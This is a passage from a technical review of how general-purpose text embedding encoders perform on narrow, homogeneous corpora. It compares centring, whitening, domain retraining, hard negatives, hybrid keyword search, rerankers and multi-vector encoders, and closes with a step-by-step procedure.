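Takeshita and colleagues prefer another explanation, that random deletion removes harmful coordinates along with useful ones. When they deleted one coordinate at a time, they found many whose removal improved the average score, including 430 of E5-large's 1,024 on classification. But each deletion changed the score very little. E5-large's score stayed between about 0.7140 and 0.7146, and if the coordinates made no real difference, about half would look harmful by chance.

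The overlap between datasets is also weak evidence. More than 20 percent of MPNet's coordinates looked harmful on five of 13 retrieval datasets. If a random 40 percent looked harmful on each dataset, about 22 percent would do so on exactly five. Identifying the harmful coordinates on some queries and testing them on others would be more convincing.

Takeshita and colleagues removed outlier coordinates, which have extreme values in the average query embedding. For five encoders, this had no more effect than removing the same number of ordinary coordinates. The exception was E5-Mistral, which had an NDCG@10 of 0.651 after removing 32 outlier coordinates and 0.626 after removing 32 ordinary ones.

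### Which encoders and tasks benefit

E5-Mistral is the most informative case because it was trained for retrieval, yet Parupudi found its variance concentrated in a few coordinates. Removing outliers helped it, and so did whitening in Mikkelsen's clinical trial. The largest variance share is therefore a better guide to whether to try such a correction than how the encoder was trained. For raw models, measuring it usually gives the expected answer, though multilingual BERT is an exception.

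The effect of these corrections depends on how the task uses the vectors. They help most clearly in similarity tests, which compare cosines across unrelated pairs, because a dominant direction can distort all of those cosines. In search, centring helps only if some documents have more of the shared offset than others. A linear classifier can undo centring or whitening by adjusting its weights, so any gain depends on how its training penalises those weights. In clustering, removing the top directions may remove the differences between groups that the user wants to find.

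A shared subject lengthens the mean vector but does not necessarily create a dominant direction. Centring is therefore the natural correction for a homogeneous corpus. Whitening and removing the top directions address a different problem, and they risk amplifying noise or deleting useful information. The evidence for centring such corpora is indirect, because none of these studies tested whether an encoder could tell near-identical documents apart after subtracting the mean of a narrow corpus or its queries without reweighting any direction.

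## Experiments that retrain or supplement the encoder

Centring and whitening can't add a distinction that an encoder's vectors lack, but retraining the encoder on text like the corpus might. Another option is to supplement the encoder, without retraining it, with a method that works from the words themselves, such as keyword search or a model that processes each query together with each candidate document. Both approaches have produced large gains on specialised text, but retraining tends to make an encoder worse on other subjects.

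### From hidden words to written queries

Domain adaptation means retraining a model for a new subject. The oldest method is continued pre-training, in which the model learns to fill in hidden words in text on that subject. It needs no labels, but it does little for search unless retrieval training follows. On the ChEmbed chemistry benchmark described below, BERT models trained on chemical, materials-science or general scientific text scored an MRR@10 of 0.10 to 0.12, compared with 0.10 for ordinary BERT. General-purpose encoders of similar size that had been trained for retrieval scored between 0.62 and 0.78.

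TSDAE, a 2021 method, trains the sentence vector itself. It deletes words from a sentence and trains a second network to rebuild the original from the encoder's single vector. This encourages the encoder to keep more of the sentence's content in the vector, but doesn't require cosine similarity to track relevance. In de la Selle's Latin test, similar training slightly lowered the success rate for finding the exact verse.

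GPL (generative pseudo-labelling), which followed in 2022, trains the encoder on queries that a language model writes for each passage. Existing encoders find similar passages to serve as negatives. A cross-encoder, which reads a query and a passage together, scores the original passage and the negative against the query, and the encoder learns to reproduce the difference between the two scores. If a supposed negative also answers the query, the difference is small, so the encoder doesn't learn to push that passage away from the query.

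Researchers first took hard negatives from the top results of BM25, according to *Remining Hard Negatives for Generative Pseudo Labeled Domain Adaptation* (2025). Later methods search with the encoder being trained and refresh the negatives as it improves.

Current systems use language models for most of this work. *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes SYNTRA, a system that starts from an unlabelled corpus and about five queries with relevant documents. SYNTRA writes queries for up to 10,000 varied documents, searches the whole corpus with each query, and grades the retrieved documents from 0 to 3. Documents graded 2 or 3 count as matches. A grade of 1 means a document looks plausible but fails the criteria, so it becomes a hard negative.

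Grading is especially useful on a homogeneous corpus because, as *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) notes, false negatives are likely in narrow domains. On 150 pairs, the grading model agreed with the majority of seven human annotators about relevance 91 percent of the time. It was less reliable at telling hard negatives from easy ones, and most of the disagreements were over that distinction.

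A filter that needs less computation discards any candidate negative that scores above a set percentage of the matching passage's score, such as 95 percent. *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025) uses a threshold of this kind. When embeddings lie in a narrow cone, the filter can discard every candidate. For example, if the matching passage scores 0.99 and unrelated texts score 0.95, the cut-off is about 0.94, which even the unrelated texts exceed.

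The gains from SYNTRA depend heavily on the starting model. In all 23 comparisons, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters did better after training on SYNTRA's data than on MS MARCO. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, already a strong encoder, gained only 1.1 to 4.6 percent on three tasks without existing training data. BGE-M3 gained 0.7, 1.5 and 27.6 percent on the same tasks. For some tasks, the example queries came from the evaluation set, which may have helped SYNTRA match the style of the test.

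Training on poorly written queries can be counterproductive. On FiQA, SYNTRA's first queries summarised the documents instead of asking what a person with a financial question would ask. The model trained on them did worse than the MS MARCO baseline, but it beat the baseline after SYNTRA revised its instructions.

### ChEmbed

In *ChEmbed*, Shiraee Kasmaee, Khodadad and colleagues (2025) adapted nomic-embed-text-v1, a general encoder with 137 million parameters, to search chemistry papers. They collected 1.19 million paragraphs from chemistry papers, 393,000 compound descriptions from the PubChem database, and 139,000 paragraphs from the ChemRxiv preprint server. Two OpenAI models wrote a question for each passage. Adding 30,000 pairs of titles and abstracts brought the training set to about 1.7 million pairs.

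For the test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 5,000 questions about a separate set of 69,457 ChemRxiv paragraphs. Only the paragraph used to write a question counts as correct.

The researchers also put 900 chemical fragments into unused slots in the vocabulary of BERT's tokeniser, which the Nomic encoder uses. The original tokeniser splits "acetaminophen" into ace/tam/ino/ph/en, while the modified one splits it into acet/amino/phen. The researchers then compared several ways of training the new tokens.

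| Encoder | MRR@10 |
|---|---|
| nomic-embed-text-v1, unchanged | 0.781 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, unchanged | 0.846 |
| ChEmbed, original vocabulary | 0.879 |
| ChEmbed, new vocabulary, everything trained together | 0.869 |
| ChEmbed, new vocabulary, old token vectors frozen | 0.878 |
| ChEmbed, new vocabulary, new token vectors trained first | 0.882 |

Nearly all of ChEmbed's gain came from training on chemistry pairs. The best way of using the new vocabulary added only 0.003 to the score, and another way lowered it. ChEmbed beat an encoder 55 times its size. The comparison included only embedding models, so it doesn't show how much of the gain keyword search could have provided.

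The new vocabulary seemed more useful for finding compounds by role, such as inhibitors of a particular enzyme, among 44,887 PubChem descriptions. Average precision was 0.176 for the original encoder, 0.203 for ChEmbed with the old vocabulary and 0.315 with the new one. But PubChem descriptions were also part of the training data. When the researchers deleted the role's name from the relevant descriptions, the original encoder's score fell to 0.052 and the best ChEmbed version's to 0.091, so much of the success had depended on the name appearing in the text.

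Training also spread the vectors out. With the original vocabulary, the average cosine between ChemRxiv passages fell from 0.570 to 0.030. This may not be why ChEmbed searches better, because centring would also have brought the average close to zero, and the researchers didn't test whether centring alone improves retrieval. Training also changed which passages were closest to each other, and only 35 percent of each passage's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. The average cosine between encyclopedia passages about chemistry fell too, from 0.517 to 0.163, yet the retrieval score on two encyclopedic tests fell from 0.728 to 0.672. Those tests have only 45 queries between them, so the drop may be chance.

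Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues also tested whether the original encoder could distinguish kinds of chemistry text. They trained a linear classifier on the unmodified vectors of 800 ChemRxiv passages and 800 encyclopedia passages, and it identified the source with 95.6 percent accuracy. Because the ChemRxiv passages were longer, the researchers repeated the test on 766 passages matched for length. Accuracy was still 93.6 percent, while a classifier given only word and character counts did no better than guessing.

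The general encoder had therefore preserved some differences among chemistry texts. Measured by cosine similarity, 86 percent of a passage's ten nearest neighbours also came from the same kind of source. But this is a coarse distinction, and formatting may have made it easier, because the encyclopedia passages, unlike the ChemRxiv ones, began with a page title.

The best ChEmbed version did worse than the original encoder on other tasks. Its average NDCG@10 on general retrieval fell from 0.544 to 0.475, and its score for clustering chemistry texts from 0.607 to 0.497.

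Dubovikov, El Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PETRA*, found a similar trade-off when they adapted Qwen3-Embedding-8B to petroleum engineering. NDCG@10 on an oil company's operating procedures rose from 0.703 to 0.757, but the average on three other subjects fell from 0.603 to 0.498. Combining the scores of the old and new encoders gave 0.763 on the procedures and 0.570 on the other subjects, but required running both encoders. The telecom fine-tuning described in the last section also improved accuracy on telecom questions and reduced it on general text.

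### Trials that vary the negatives

If encoders miss fine distinctions because their training negatives were too easy, harder negatives from the same subject should help. In the most direct test, reported in *GreenLeaf Law Embed Tiny*, Saka (2026) trained a legal encoder with 0.6 billion parameters for the company JudicialMind and compared four kinds of negatives on a legal retrieval benchmark.

| Negatives | NDCG@10 (×100) |
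|---|---|
| Other texts in the batch only | 66.5 |
| Random texts | 68.8 |
| Hard negatives chosen without regard to legal field | 71.5 |
| Hard negatives chosen by legal criteria | 75.1 |

These results fit the argument well. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a general encoder of the same size, scored 69.9, so legal training beat it only with hard negatives. But the other texts in a batch already serve as random negatives, so the gain from adding random texts suggests that the number of negatives changed too. The paper also describes its legal criteria inconsistently, saying in one passage that the negatives came from the same jurisdiction and period and in another that they came from different ones. There are no repeated runs.

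The quality of the matching pairs mattered even more in Saka's experiments. Removing 150,000 pairs curated by legal professionals lowered the score to 66.9, although 3.25 million other pairs remained. The survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) cites an argument that narrow domains need good data and carefully chosen negatives, and that synthetic data should be used only when real data is very limited.

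In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled trial on general text. They trained BERT on MS MARCO and varied only the negatives. The table shows NDCG@5.

| Test collection | Batch only | Batch plus one hard negative | Hard negative only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA (finance) | 0.209 | 0.218 | 0.216 |
| TREC-COVID (medical research) | 0.571 | 0.611 | 0.568 |
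| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.435 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| NFCorpus (nutrition and medicine) | 0.303 | 0.287 | 0.278 |
| SCIDOCS (scientific papers) | 0.096 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Average of 14 collections | 0.475 | 0.493 | 0.487 |

Hard negatives improved results on average but worsened them on two of the five specialised collections. Merrick's topic-sorted batches had also had mixed effects, helping on FiQA and TREC-COVID and hurting on SCIDOCS. The hard negatives came from web search, so the trial tests hardness in general and can't show what negatives from a narrow subject would do. Encoders trained with hard negatives also ranked machine-written passages above equivalent human-written ones more often. This side effect, which was the subject of the paper, could matter in a corpus that contains both.

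ChEmbed did worse when trained with seven selected negatives per question than when it used the rest of the batch as negatives. This seems to contradict the case for hard negatives, but the ordinary batches probably supplied plenty of close negatives, along with thousands of easier ones. Each batch held 16,384 pairs, all about chemistry. If 1,000 of the 1.7 million training passages concern a question's narrow topic, about ten of them appear in each batch.

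Hard negatives written by a language model can also make retrieval worse. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) reports an NDCG@10 of 56.8 with negatives mined from the collection, 53.2 with negatives written by an earlier method, and 59.0 with its own method. The encoder may learn to recognise machine-written text instead of wrong answers. Written negatives that stayed on topic but got a finer detail wrong raised the score to 59.8. PETRA's negatives are similar. One describes the right upgrades at the wrong refinery, and another describes the right refinery but leaves out the fact the query asks for.

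The trials support using close negatives, with safeguards against false negatives. None measured whether harder negatives also spread a speciality's vectors apart, so the claim that easy negatives cause crowding remains untested.

### Adding keyword search

Keyword search works from the words themselves, so a rare product code or drug name can decide the result even if the encoder blurred it. A hybrid system combines both rankings. The most common method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives each document

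1/(60 + keyword rank) + 1/(60 + embedding rank)

The method uses only ranks, so a narrow range of scores does no harm, but it also ignores the confidence of each ranking. A document ranked first by the encoder and fiftieth by keywords gets a combined score of 0.0255, less than the 0.0286 for a document ranked tenth by both.

The main alternative is a weighted average of the scores. Each list is first rescaled to run from 0 to 1, because cosines that differ by hundredths would hardly affect a sum with BM25 scores that differ by several points. Rescaling also cancels a shared weight that is the same for every document, since the rescaled cosine is (s − s_min)/(s_max − s_min), where s is the residual similarity.

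*As We May Search* (2026) reports results for reciprocal rank fusion on three collections, and *KG-First, LLM-Fallback* (2026) reports results for occupational skill standards.

| Collection | Measure | Keywords | Embeddings | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill standards | NDCG@5 | 0.474 | 0.874 | 0.948 |
| SciFact | NDCG@10 | 0.544 | 0.640 | 0.651 |
| FiQA | NDCG@10 | 0.263 | 0.545 | 0.512 |
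| Natural Questions (general) | NDCG@10 | 0.583 | 0.888 | 0.833 |

Combining the rankings helped on SciFact, where keyword search was nearly as good as embeddings, but hurt on FiQA and Natural Questions, where keyword search was much weaker. Chauhan and Agarwal (2026) found the same pattern for reciprocal rank fusion on seven collections in *The Fusion Tax*. A weighted average that favoured the embeddings was safer and beat BGE-small, a small general encoder, on all seven, but it still gave 8 to 21 percent of queries a worse ranking than embeddings alone. These losses persisted with larger and newer encoders, and simple features of a query couldn't reliably predict them.

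Combining keywords with embeddings can help more with finding documents than with ordering them. *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners for BioASQ* (2026) reports that, for 3,986 biomedical questions, the top 200 results contained 80.6 percent of the relevant documents with keywords, about 83 percent with embeddings and 99.3 percent with both. The two methods must rarely have missed the same document, since independent misses would have left about 3 percent unfound. *CeQe* (2026) reports a much smaller average gain over embeddings, with 4.3 percent more relevant documents in the top 100.

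Keyword search still helps after retraining. In *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), which covers specialist Greek text, a fine-tuned encoder scored 0.667 within its domain, and adding BM25 keyword search raised this to 0.680. Outside the domain, BM25 alone scored 0.644 and the combination scored 0.672.

The computing time is modest. The skill-standards system took a median of 20 milliseconds for keyword search and 187.5 milliseconds for hybrid search. The biomedical system answered in under 100 milliseconds.

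### Adding a reranker

A reranker is a cross-encoder that rescores the first results of a search. It can compare "over 15 percent" in a query with "5 percent" in a document directly, because it doesn't compress the document in advance. But it has to process each query-document pair separately, and it can't recover a document that the first search missed.

Dubovikov and colleagues report scores for Qwen3-Reranker-8B without any petroleum training.

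| Collection | Unchanged encoder | With unchanged reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Operating procedures | 0.703 | 0.802 |
| Earth science | 0.334 | 0.302 |
| FiQA | 0.613 | 0.555 |
| SciFact | 0.795 | 0.801 |
| NFCorpus | 0.405 | 0.425 |

The reranker improved the score on the operating procedures by almost twice as much as retraining the encoder had, but it lowered the scores on earth science and FiQA. Training the reranker raised the earth-science score to 0.436. The paper presents this as a 44 percent gain, but the gain over the encoder without a reranker is 31 percent.

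Reranking has also produced mixed results elsewhere. On the skill standards, it made the hybrid's results worse and took over two seconds. Chauhan and Agarwal found that a strong reranker improved every search method on only three of their seven collections. After reranking, results were usually similar whether the candidates came from embeddings or from a weighted hybrid.

Reranking time varies widely between models. On a data-centre graphics card, *CeQe* measured 43.5 milliseconds per query to rerank 128 passages with a small model based on MiniLM, and 409.6 milliseconds with one from the BGE family.

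### One vector per token

A multi-vector encoder skips pooling. To score a document, it finds the best match for each query token and adds up the results:

score = Σ_i max_j (q_i · d_j)

where q_i are the query's token vectors and d_j the document's. A word such as "may" in a contract clause then keeps a vector of its own instead of contributing a thirtieth of an average. The token vectors can still share an offset, so the scores may remain close together.

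The strongest evidence for multi-vector encoders is the near-perfect score one achieved on the LIMIT test. But LIMIT's documents are artificial, and comparable measurements on contracts or clinical notes are hard to find. The main drawback of these encoders is the storage they need. Storing 128 numbers for each token of a 300-token passage takes 50 times as much space as storing a single vector of 768 numbers, before any compression.

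### A procedure for a narrow corpus

Someone with a general encoder and a homogeneous corpus can try the following steps in order and stop once the results are good enough. The easiest and least risky steps come first, although retraining may well give the largest gain.

1. **Label a small test set.** Start with a few dozen real queries, and collect several hundred before choosing between systems with similar scores. Judge the top results of both the encoder and BM25, and accept every correct document. A chemist who checked 50 ChEmbed test cases, half of them apparent failures, found another strongly relevant passage in 32. Include texts that differ only in details that matter, such as a dose. Set some queries aside for the final comparison.

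2. **Run the diagnostics.** Compare the corpus with general text and check the ranking on the labelled queries. If the ranking is good, a high average cosine needs no repair. Mikkelsen's most crowded retrieval-trained encoders were also among the best at finding clinical documents.

3. **Set thresholds from the corpus's own scores.** Compare the scores of labelled matches with those of similar but wrong texts, and choose a cut-off with an acceptable error rate. A cut-off borrowed from another encoder can fail badly, as the chatbot cache study found.

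4. **Try cheap corrections.** Compute the final scores in 32-bit precision, test a retrieval prompt and subtract the mean of the queries. Whitening is worth testing mainly on raw vectors or when a few coordinates dominate. These trials cost little: Zuo and Khashabi completed 675 retrieval runs in about 36 hours on one consumer graphics card. Expect small gains, and keep a correction only if it helps on queries that played no part in fitting it.

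5. **Add keyword search or a reranker.** If the right documents are missing from the first hundred results, try keyword search, with a weight tuned on the labelled queries. If they are present but too low, try a reranker. Count the queries that get worse as well as the average, since both methods can do harm.

6. **Retrain last.** Generate queries that resemble real ones, take negatives from the same corpus, and have a language model or an expert remove those that are actually correct. Compare the result with the best system from step 5, because a reranker alone outperformed the retrained encoder on the petroleum procedures. If the system also has to search other subjects, test those too and consider combining the old and new encoders' scores. Each new version of the encoder also requires embedding the whole corpus again and resetting the thresholds.
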